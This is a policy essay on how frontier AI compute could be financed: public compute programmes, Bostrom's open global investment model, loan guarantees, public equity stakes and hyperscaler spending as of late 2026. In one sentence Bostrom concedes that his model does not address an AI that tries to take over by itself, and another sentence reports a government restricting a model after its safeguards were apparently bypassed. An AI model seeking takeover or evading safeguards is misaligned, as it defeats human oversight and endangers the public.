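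The two classifications differ on NAIRR. Davies and Vipra call it direct provision because it gives researchers computing through a public programme. *The Global Rise of Public AI* classifies it as outsourced because most of its resources are donations from companies, and Sitaraman and Pascal say for much the same reason that it is "not truly public". NAIRR includes some government supercomputers, but companies own most of what it offers, and private partners contributed more than twice as much to the pilot as the federal government did.

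### Conditions on public money

Companies may end up with most of the benefits, whoever owns the machines. Governments can set conditions on access to prevent this. EuroHPC lets companies use its machines for free if they publish their results, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) lists a ban on resale among India's conditions. Davies and Vipra found that few programmes ask for a share of profits or equity.

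In *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, Mazzucato (2026) argues that governments should ask for more in return when they back private firms. In 2009 the US Department of Energy backed loans of $465 million to the carmaker Tesla and $500 million to Solyndra, a solar panel manufacturer. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later and taxpayers bore the loss. Tesla succeeded, but the agreement would have given the government shares only if the company had failed. Mazzucato argues that the government should instead have received shares if Tesla succeeded, so that the gains could cover the loss on Solyndra and pay for new investments.

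Mazzucato also favours conditions on how companies behave. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $53 billion for the American chip industry, barred recipients from spending the money on dividends or share buybacks. Companies with projects above $150 million had to share profits beyond a set threshold and provide childcare plans for their workers. For AI, she suggests that public institutions could keep equity, licences or ownership of data, and that governments could direct development towards goals such as better healthcare.

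Mazzucato's justification is partly historical. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA funded research on speech recognition long before companies could sell the technology. She argues that taxpayers should share in the rewards because they took the early risks. Critics who want governments to remove obstacles to building reply that conditions slow investment. Mazzucato accepts that too many conditions can do this, but says that all contracts have terms and that good terms can push companies to innovate.

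Conditions on public support work only if companies want the support. The entire CHIPS Act provided less than a tenth of what the hyperscalers plan to spend on AI in 2026. A company that can raise its own money may refuse a subsidy with demanding terms, so Mazzucato's approach is likely to affect universities, start-ups and chip factories more than the leading AI developers. Early public funding gives taxpayers a moral argument for a share of today's profits, but no contract that the government could enforce.

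### Owning machines or renting them

The public-goods argument justifies paying for researchers' compute, but it doesn't show that the government should own the computers, because a university could do much the same research with a voucher for a commercial cloud. Davies and Vipra found that most researchers and start-ups need only small clusters for development work, and many AI projects need flexible access rather than time on a large shared machine. Renting suits these needs well and leaves the provider with much of the risk of choosing the wrong hardware, a risk Britain took on itself with ARCHER2.

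Advocates of public ownership answer that vouchers preserve the dependence on private firms that they want to reduce. If the government pays Amazon to serve researchers, Amazon becomes stronger and the government still has no alternative. Sitaraman and Pascal add that a public data centre needn't earn profits for shareholders, although this saves money only if the government runs it about as efficiently as a company would. They also argue that agencies which outsource everything lose the staff who can tell a good contract from a bad one. That is a good reason to hire experts, but a government can do so and still rent its machines.

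Public ownership also reduces dependence on private firms less than it seems to. A government that runs its own data centre with Nvidia chips no longer depends on Amazon for that computing power, but it still depends on Nvidia, whose software makes it hard to switch to other chips. The designers of Britain's Dawn supercomputer chose Intel chips partly for this reason. Davies and Vipra warn that governments which insist on specialised AI hardware have fewer suppliers to choose from and less bargaining power.

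The case for government-owned compute is strongest where a supplier's refusal or conflict of interest would do serious harm. Military systems and confidential government records are examples. Independent testing may be another, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers and also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. A tester shouldn't need their permission to keep working. For most university research, advocates of public ownership haven't shown that owning is better than renting, and vouchers could give researchers more compute sooner.

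## The case for leaving construction to private firms

A government that leaves the building of frontier AI to companies can still regulate what they build, buy what they sell, lend them money or own shares in them. Supporters of this arrangement think that companies build faster and better than governments do, and that a government can get most of the control it needs without paying for the data centres.

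### Why a public copy would lag

Lockwood worked on government supercomputers before he joined the AI infrastructure business, so he has experience in both sectors, though his income now comes from the private one. He argues against Sitaraman and Pascal's public option. He calls their plan to build frontier models for safety research "not tractable, full stop", because the government would have to compete directly with the world's largest AI companies. He says training a second set of frontier models would be very expensive "even by government standards", and he would rather see the government work with the companies that already train them.

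Lockwood considers staff the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that a public programme would attract people who believe in its mission and whom it could afford. Lockwood answers that AI specialists can always leave for a company, and that higher pay alone wouldn't keep them because they also want a clear purpose and a workplace that supports its best performers.

Lockwood also doubts that public machines would run reliably enough. He would like to see a leading government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion, rather than run a few steps for a paper. Politics can also interrupt the work. When Congress failed to pass a budget during his time in government, he kept his salary only because he worked for a contractor that continued to pay him. A company loses a great deal of money if a data centre full of chips sits idle for days, and Lockwood says its shareholders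 wouldn't tolerate it.

Sitaraman and Pascal point to the US government's long record of innovation. Lockwood argues that this record comes from fields where nobody could make money, such as the moon landing and nuclear weapons, while AI improves products that are already profitable. He also warns that strict regulation could lead AI companies to move abroad, which railways and local electricity suppliers cannot do.

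Sitaraman and Pascal have good replies to some of these arguments. Lockwood's examples of success include the Department of Energy's laboratories, where contractors run the sites and companies such as IBM and HPE build the computers. But the government owns those computers, including Summit and Frontier. The laboratories show that public ownership can work when private firms do much of the building and operating, which is fairly close to a public option. The same arrangement could protect a public AI centre from a budget shutdown, as it protected Lockwood's salary.

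Lockwood also asks when a major technology company has ever withheld a critical product from the government over a policy disagreement. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a recent partial example. Anthropic had supplied its models for classified government work on the condition that nobody used them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly objected to these limits. Many people will think Anthropic was right, but a supplier was deciding how its government customer could use its models.

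His claim that frontier developers' facilities are at least as secure as classified data centres is harder to defend, because Belfield reports weak security.

The critique is most convincing about frontier models. It is much less convincing about public compute for universities, since Lockwood praises the federal programmes that already provide it.

In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian argues that legislators would fight over where to put a government data centre, and that later administrations might insist on union labour or American-made equipment. He adds that whoever held power could influence which newspapers a government model trusted. That danger is serious for a public chatbot, but much less so for a computer that runs scientists' own programs. Nighohossian also thinks the government shouldn't own AI companies, so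 people who want private construction disagree about public shareholding.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes how private construction could work if AGI is near. He regards the present situation as a rough, incomplete version of his model, which has five elements:

1. The companies that develop AGI welcome shareholders from all over the world.
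2. Governments reduce the risk that they will expropriate those companies.
3. The companies strengthen their internal governance.
4. The host government sets rules for responsible development, forms a public-private partnership with the companies, or does both.
5. Countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

In Bostrom's main example, a single American company leads the field. Anyone in the world could buy its ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Shares with ten votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders might hold shares with a thousand votes. Even rival states could invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20% per country. The model also allows several competing companies, as there are today, and he doesn't say which version is better.

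The US government could still ban unsafe products, halt development until the company met safety standards, and vet its staff. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make this promise more credible, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to its American data centres, which would shut down if enough of those governments stopped sending approval.

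Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect the company, because influential people in many countries would lose money if a government seized it. A rival state that owned shares would also have a little less reason to race or sabotage the project. He concedes that this wouldn't be enough today to make America's rivals give up their own AGI efforts.

He compares the model with three better-known proposals. A "Manhattan Project" would need massive public funding and exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score about 0.96. He estimates that global stock ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90–0.92, but ownership of AI companies may not be, because founders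 and early investors hold such large shares.

A "CERN for AGI" would include more countries, but it would still need public money and would have the security problem that Belfield describes. Intelsat is closer to Bostrom's model, since its members invested in it, voted roughly in proportion to their investments and earned a return. The main difference is that Bostrom would let private investors in, so governments wouldn't have to find the money or negotiate a treaty first. None of these designs would stop competitors by itself, and the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up its own satellite network.

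Bostrom also trusts American property law more than American promises to other governments. In 1946 the United States cut Britain off from the nuclear technology they had developed together, despite a wartime agreement to keep cooperating. The US Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign ones, when it takes their property. He admits that other countries might still prefer an Intelsat-style project, because it could look more legitimate than a foreign company and less of the tax on its profits would go to the United States.

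A commenter on the forum LessWrong, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because of the dangers of AI, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that the presumption should be against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them more, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion.

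Another reader argued that insiders often benefit from a company more than its other shareholders do, and that the pursuit of profit can corrupt people. Bostrom answered that government officials abuse their positions too, and that the choice may depend on how much you trust the particular people likely to run each kind of project. A third reader thought the model amounted to letting companies do as they like. Bostrom replied that under the model either the company or the government could stop a dangerous system, whereas only the government could stop one in a Manhattan Project. He accepted that the model doesn't specifically address an AI that tries to take over by itself, but said the alternatives don't either.

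The second and fourth elements are in tension. Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, so the government might need its own representatives inside the company. But the more closely officials direct a company, the less investors will value a promise to respect its independence. He recognises the problem and suggests extra safeguards for shareholders, but the two aims may still conflict in an emergency, when both would matter most.

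### Who loses if demand disappoints

In Bostrom's model, governments can choose whether to invest. Those that want to support private construction have four main tools, which differ in how much taxpayers lose if companies build data centres that attract too few customers.

| Tool | Who bears the loss | What control the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | The company and its investors, except for what the government has promised to buy | Terms in the contract, with more influence if the government is the main customer |
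| Loan guarantee | Shareholders first, then taxpayers instead of the lenders | Conditions in the guarantee |
| Equity stake | All shareholders, including taxpayers | Votes, board seats or vetoes, if the shares carry them |
| Public fund | The people the fund pays, plus taxpayers if public money bought the shares | Anything from none to a controlling vote, depending on the fund's rules |

Purchase contracts can give a government a lot of control over its suppliers. The US government usually owns no direct stake in defence companies such as Lockheed Martin, but it is their main customer. It also decides who gets a security clearance, puts inspectors in their factories and can make them fill its orders first. AI developers have many other customers, so the government's spending gives it less power over them.

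A government can also use its legal powers and its influence. The Cairo Review predicts that leading American developers will remain private while they take on classified work, report more to the US government and give it priority in a crisis. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. It did this without owning any of the company, although nobody had settled which officials had the authority to decide.

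A loan guarantee is a government promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Suppose a company builds a $40 billion data centre with $10 billion of its own money and $30 billion in guaranteed loans. If demand is lower than expected and the site is worth only $18 billion, shareholders lose their $10 billion and taxpayers pay the other $12 billion. If the project succeeds, the lenders get their interest and the shareholders keep the remaining profit. The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper but gives lenders less reason to check whether the data centre will pay for itself.

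In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". After people attacked the idea online, she said only that the private sector and government should both play their part. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares her suggestion with nineteenth-century loans and land grants to American railways, which let companies take the rewards while the public bore the risks. It argues that any company with public backing should have to offer its computing power to everyone on fair and equal terms.

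That condition would protect customers and competitors from a monopoly, but it wouldn't repay taxpayers for a failed loan. To cover that risk, the government would need to charge a fee for the guarantee or take a share of the profits from successful projects.

Buying shares gives taxpayers part of any gains, but they can lose everything they put in. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of this was chip subsidies that Intel had already won but not yet received, and the other $3.2 billion came from the Secure Enclave programme. Taxpayers therefore got shares for $5.7 billion that the government had been about to give Intel anyway.

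The size of the government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. The government got no seat on Intel's board, but it can veto some decisions at US Steel through a "golden share". It can also take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. The Department of Energy agreed to let the mining company Lithium Americas delay its loan payments in exchange for warrants on 5% of the company. Warrants let taxpayers profit if a borrower does well, which is what Mazzucato thinks was missing from the Tesla loan.

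The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, objects that the government is supposed to be a referee and now has a stake in some of the teams. He adds that it invested without approval from Congress. The government can have a similar conflict of interest without owning shares. Under a January 2026 rule, it takes an estimated 15–20% of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, as Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) reports, so it earns more when it permits more sales.

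### The 2026 debate on public stakes

A public fund can hold shares in many companies and pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026 so that people without investments could benefit from AI. By June, Trump was describing public stakes as a "partnership with the American public", but Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed.

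The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more ambitious bill. Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over half of their stock as a one-time tax (AP, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). Sanders estimated the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion. A yearly payment of 5% would come to roughly $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. Seven commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions they considered harmful to the public.

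The public could lose income if AI companies' values collapsed. If the fund lost half its value, a 5% payment would fall to about $500 per person, and any public services that had come to rely on the fund would need other money. Sanders said that the public would lose nothing, which is true only in the sense that the government wouldn't have bought the shares. The tax would also take half of existing shareholders' AI holdings, including those of pension funds. Bostrom wants governments to rule out this kind of confiscation.

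TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing. It also reported that, among Trump's divided advisers, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Norway's. Norway's fund, which Sanders has praised, holds no more than 10% of any listed company.

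In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other leading developers to do the same. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports small public stakes but warns that companies could use them for political protection, because a government that profits from a company may hesitate to investigate it or may rescue it when it fails. He therefore wants a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with few or no voting rights and no promise of a bailout. Such a fund would give the public a share of the profits but almost no say in how companies develop AI.

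In October, Anthropic offered a private alternative, a public benefit fund that would receive 5% of its shares if shareholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). But the fund would belong to Anthropic, which had not yet said how it would choose who benefits. The same month, Trump said the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports, though he ruled out nationalising the leading developers.

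By the end of November he was also considering a stake in Nvidia. This would be especially awkward because the government controls Nvidia's exports and Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars in its shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, and CBS News quotes DeHaven as expecting them to investigate the government's holdings in 2027.

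Public funds are mainly a way of sharing the wealth from AI, and most of these plans for AI developers would do little to pay for data centres. A company gets no new money to build with when it gives away 5% of its shares or loses half of them to a tax.

### Four questions behind the disagreement

Supporters of state projects, public compute and private construction disagree partly because they answer four questions differently.

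Belfield doubts that even the largest companies could buy a trillion-dollar cluster. Bostrom agrees that few private investors can supply hundreds of billions of dollars, but companies can raise money from many more investors by selling shares on the stock market. Governments can tax and borrow, but they have to persuade voters that AI deserves the money.

If Lockwood is right about staff and reliability, a government could buy a frontier-sized cluster and still fail to produce a frontier model. Sitaraman and Pascal think public agencies can build the expertise they lack.

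Supporters of a larger public role point to the F-35, Intelsat, the Manhattan Project and early research funding as precedents. Lockwood thinks we can learn little from these successes about an industry in which private firms already want to invest.

If one country pays for a programme to reach AGI first, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends, its rivals could respond by spending more themselves. A joint international project might reduce competition, and so might the foreign shareholders in Bostrom's model.

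## Whether governments can raise the money

Fiscal capacity is how much a state could tax or borrow without badly damaging its economy or frightening its lenders. An appropriation is the money its legislature approves for a particular purpose. Arguments about whether governments can afford frontier AI often confuse the two, and in rich countries appropriations are usually the tighter limit.

A government that can borrow money may still lack the votes to spend it. Congress authorised American chip subsidies in January 2021 but didn't fund them until it passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, though the United States could have borrowed the money at any time. The federal government spends around $7 trillion a year and borrows nearly $2 trillion of it. The gap between capacity and votes was even clearer in Germany, which for years could have borrowed at very low interest rates, but its constitution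 restricted new debt. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund over twelve years.

Britain reached the limits of its borrowing capacity in September 2022, when the government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Investors sold British government bonds so fast that the Bank of England had to step in and buy them. The government's large majority in parliament did not reassure its lenders. The European Union's members are rich, but the EU's own budget is only about 1% of their national income, and every member government must agree before the budget ceiling can rise.

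### Company spending and public budgets

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which added up the companies' forecasts at the end of October. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The government figures below are rounded and refer to the 2025 or 2026 budget year.

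| Spender | What the money covers | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| US defence budget | Pay, operations, weapons and research | $900 billion–1 trillion |
| Four US technology companies | All capital expenditure | $720–740 billion |
| European Union | The whole EU budget | about €190 billion ($220 billion) |
| US federal government | Research and development | about $200 billion |
| UK government | Research and development | about £20 billion ($27 billion) |

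The four companies invest more than three times what the US government spends on research and development, and roughly half of that government spending is military. Amazon's capital budget alone is about the size of the entire EU budget. Only the US defence budget is larger than the four companies' total, and well under half of the defence budget buys equipment or research.

The company total includes some spending outside AI, such as the robots and satellites in Amazon's $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Even so, no government could match these companies by rearranging its science budget. To pay $290 billion for one very large machine out of its existing research money, the United States would have to cancel all other federal research for almost a year and a half. The money would have to come from new taxes, borrowing or cuts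 elsewhere, and Congress would have to vote for them.

### AI, the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Comparing dollar amounts across eighty years is misleading, so economists usually divide spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) does this for the four companies above plus Oracle. The five companies' capital expenditure equalled 0.6% of US GDP in 2022. For 2026 the paper uses forecasts from earlier in the year, which total $755 billion, or 2.4% of a GDP of about $31.5 trillion. Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

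The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the dollars of the time, when US GDP was around $225 billion. Apollo cost about $25 billion between 1960 and 1973, and US GDP was a little over $800 billion in 1966, the program's peak year. People calculate very different shares of GDP from these figures.

| Programme | Peak year's spending ÷ that year's GDP | Total spending ÷ one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
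| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Apollo | 0.4% | 3% |
| Capital expenditure of five AI companies | 2.4% (2026 forecast) | 4.3% (2024–2026) |

GDP is a yearly amount, so it makes more sense to divide one year's spending by it than a programme's total cost. By that measure, the AI companies are spending about six times as large a share of GDP as either programme did at its peak. Using total cost makes long programmes look large, because it compares a decade or more of Apollo spending with a single year of output. Taking Apollo's share from the last column and AI's from the middle one would therefore make Apollo look bigger than AI. Some tables also use the whole NASA budget, which peaked at about 0.7% of GDP, instead of Apollo's share of it.

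Six times is probably too high. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies report worldwide spending, while the GDP is American. Their total also includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. A rough correction is to subtract the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, before the boom, and count 70% of the rest as American. Epoch AI uses 70% to approximate the American share of hyperscalers' investment when it estimates spending on networking equipment. This leaves about $420 billion, or 1.3% of GDP, which is still about three times the peak of either programme.

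Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) gets a higher share, about 3.5% of GDP or more than $1 trillion a year, by counting all US investment in software, computers and data centres. But around three-quarters of that investment is in software, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

The comparison with Apollo shows that private investors are now paying for something larger than governments have paid for in the past. A state project wouldn't necessarily cost as much, since a government might want only one machine.

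### One large machine, year by year

The nine-gigawatt machine that Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2030 would cost $290 billion, of which $200 billion is for hardware and the rest for buildings. To turn that into a yearly cost, we need to know how long everything lasts. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40. With six years for the hardware and 20 for the buildings:

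$200 billion ÷ 6 + $90 billion ÷ 20 ≈ $38 billion a year

If the chips became obsolete after three years, the yearly cost would be about $71 billion. The table shows these sums as shares of GDP, using rounded GDP figures of $31.5 trillion for the United States, $5 trillion for Germany, $4 trillion for the United Kingdom and $2.3 trillion for Canada.

| Country | Yearly cost, chips last six years | Yearly cost, chips last three years | Whole purchase price in one year |
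|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.12% of GDP | 0.23% | 0.9% |
| Germany | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| United Kingdom | 0.9% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| Canada | 1.6% | 3.1% | 12.6% |

The United States could clearly afford this. As a share of GDP, the yearly cost is less than a third of the Manhattan Project's at its peak, assuming the chips last six years. Germany could probably afford it too, since its new infrastructure fund averages about €42 billion a year, a little more than the machine would cost. For Britain, $38 billion a year is about 40% more than the government spends on all research and development. For Canada, it is more, as a share of GDP, than the country spent on its armed forces in 2023. Both countries could technically pay, but it is hard to imagine either parliament agreeing to it.

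These percentages leave out running costs and interest. Running nine gigawatts around the clock would use about 79 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost almost $5 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. Interest at 4% would add about $6 billion a year on average if the government repaid the debt steadily. The total would be nearly $50 billion a year, not counting researchers' pay or the compute for their experiments. The $200 billion is only a projection of past trends, and the real machine could cost much more or much less.

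Most of the expense recurs because aging chips need to be replaced. A government that replaced its hardware every six years at the same price would spend about $670 billion on hardware over the 20-year life of the buildings, and $90 billion on the buildings themselves. It could spend less if it only wanted to match the old machine's performance. The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues measured imply that a dollar bought about a third more performance each year. At that rate, the same performance would cost about a fifth of the original price after six years. A government that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to pay the full price again, or more.

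An AI machine is harder to fund politically than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, the programmes people compare it with. Spending on both fell once they had reached their goals, but a legislature that voted for a frontier machine in 2030 would be asked for another large sum within a few years, perhaps after an election had changed its majority.

### Did the companies run out of money?

Belfield forecast in 2024 that the largest clusters would strain or exceed what companies could pay. Two years of company accounts now allow a partial test of that forecast.

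Amazon's capital expenditure was $83 billion in 2024 and Alphabet's was $53 billion, according to Wachter and Wachter. Each company now plans to spend around $200 billion in a single year, which is what Pilz and colleagues projected the hardware for their 2030 machine would cost. Aschenbrenner expected each of the technology giants to invest hundreds of billions. That now looks closer to the truth, though his forecast depended on AI revenue that no company had earned when he wrote.

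Belfield was right that spending on this scale would be a strain. The usual measure is free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). Alphabet's was negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, as The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports. It fell further in the third, to about minus $9 billion, partly because of a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine. Amazon's free cash flow had also been negative for a time in 2022. But the trend is the same at nearly all of the four companies. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free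 cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive.

This spending is spread over many sites that serve many customers, and a company can stop after building half of them. That makes it less risky than the single cluster costing hundreds of billions that Belfield had in mind, although every site would suffer if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

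His doubt that any company could buy a trillion-dollar cluster remains untested. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will together spend about $1.09 trillion in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the combined spending of the four largest is likely to reach a trillion. Amazon alone would need more than four years at its 2026 rate of spending to buy such a cluster, even if it bought nothing else.

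### Where the money comes from

Most of the money still comes from the companies' existing businesses. Over the past year, Amazon's operating cash flow covered about four-fifths of its capital expenditure. Alphabet's covered about the same share in the third quarter, $42.3 billion of $51.4 billion. Some of this cash already comes from renting out AI hardware. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

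Companies borrow much of the rest. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian news report, says the five companies issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026. They have also begun to sell large amounts of new stock, which would have seemed unnecessary when they could pay for everything in cash. Alphabet expanded a share offering to $84.75 billion in June. In October Meta announced a plan to sell $97.5 billion of shares, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026).

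Meta hasn't raised all of that yet. It is selling $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive theirs. The dividend is 6.5% a year until 2029, when the preferred shares convert to ordinary shares (Meta, 2026). Meta would raise the other $60 billion by gradually selling shares at market prices, starting in 2027 at the earliest, but it hasn't settled the details.

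Companies can also have outside investors put up most of the money for data centres and equipment, then rent them. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them once they are ready. SpaceX has arranged for an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo Global Management to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, for total principal payments of about $40 billion. A company's capital expenditure can therefore understate how much it has promised to pay.

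Suppliers also invest. Reuters reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were interested in buying up to a combined $5 billion of Meta's shares. All three sell chips, so Meta may spend part of that money on their products. The sums are small beside Meta's budget, but investors worry about such circular finance because it can make demand look stronger than it is.

### What a loss of confidence would change

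On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell 12%, their worst day ever, after it reported weak advertising revenue and a larger outflow of cash. Amazon's fell as much as 7% after the market closed that day, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Both companies kept their spending plans for 2026 and said they would spend more in 2027. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to other companies delivering capacity late.

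A longer fall would make raising money more expensive. Meta sold its ordinary shares at $625 each, so it needs to sell about 40 million to raise $25 billion. At half that price it would need to sell 80 million, and existing shareholders would own less of the company. Lenders would also ask for higher interest, and some might stop financing data centres whose only tenant is an AI developer.

The largest companies would probably slow their investment rather than stop it. Amazon and Alphabet could pay for roughly four-fifths of their current investment without borrowing, and Alphabet also has $265 billion in cash and securities. The companies have also signed contracts that would be costly to break. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031. Meta has committed about $825 billion. These contracts would keep construction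 going for a while after investors turned against it, but they would also leave the companies with bills they couldn't easily reduce.

Developers and smaller cloud companies would be in trouble much sooner than the hyperscalers because they have no advertising or retail business to fall back on. Their difficulties could then spread to the hyperscalers. If investors stopped funding OpenAI and Anthropic, both would rent fewer machines, which would reduce the hyperscalers' cloud revenue.

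Wachter and Wachter write that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. In their model, the investment projected for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its previous level. They infer this number from the spending, assuming that companies invest sensibly, so it is an estimate of what the companies must expect and not evidence that they are right.

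A government that waited for a crash in the AI industry could buy chips cheaply, but it would have only a few years to use them before they fell far behind newer ones. AI chips lose their value faster than the optical fibre laid during the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which carried internet traffic for decades after the boom ended in a wave of bankruptcies.

A crash would also weaken public finances, though probably by less than the size of the boom suggests. Wachter and Wachter credit AI investment with about a fifth of US growth in the year to the end of 2025. After subtracting imported computers, Apricitas finds that AI investment accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4% annualised growth in the third quarter of 2025.

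The US government could still borrow in those conditions, as it did in 2008 and 2020 when many private borrowers could not, so it could keep funding AI after private investors stopped. But Congress would have to approve hundreds of billions of dollars for AI just after investors had decided it was unprofitable, and AI companies might be asking for loan guarantees at the same time. Supporters of a state project would need a reason other than profit, such as security or science.

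## What governments have bought so far

Governments have bought research supercomputers or helped pay for computing that companies own. Most of these programmes cost between $100 million and a few billion dollars, spread over several years. No government has publicly reported owning an AI supercomputer as large as those the leading developers use.

Official totals are hard to compare because some include years of running costs and others count private money that officials only hope to attract. A government may also announce a sum long before its legislature approves it. The table shows the main programmes at the end of November 2026.

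| Programme | Owner of the machines | Public money announced | Spent, awarded or available so far | Size | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Isambard-AI and Dawn | Universities, with state funding | £250 million | £225 million for Isambard-AI | 5,448 and 1,024 chips | July 2025 |
| UK: national AI supercomputer | Public | £750 million | £150 million of chip purchases planned for 2026 | Not announced | 2030 |
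| EU: JUPITER | Public | €500 million, including six years' operation | Built | About 24,000 chips | September 2025 |
| Switzerland: Alps | Public | About 100 million francs | Built | 10,752 chips | September 2024 |
| US: new Energy Department machines | Shared with firms | $1 billion for two of them, including private money | Unclear | 110,000 chips at one laboratory | 2026–2028 |
| EU: gigafactories | Groups led by companies | Up to €10 billion | €1 billion from the EU | Up to seven sites, each with over 100,000 chips | About 2028 |
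| US: NAIRR | Mostly companies | $2.6 billion proposed | Pilot, mostly donations | About 5,000 H100-equivalents | Pilot since January 2024 |
| Canada: AI Compute Access Fund | Companies | C$1 billion | C$118 million awarded | Depends on what firms rent | Already paying |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | Companies | ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) | About ₹9.7 billion budgeted to March 2026 | About 38,000 chips | 2025 |

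### Machines that governments own

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of supercomputers for researchers, public bodies and small companies. The government put £250 million into the first two, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with about the rated speed of an H100, so it is roughly 3% the size of Colossus in March 2025. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that Dawn had 1,024 Intel chips.

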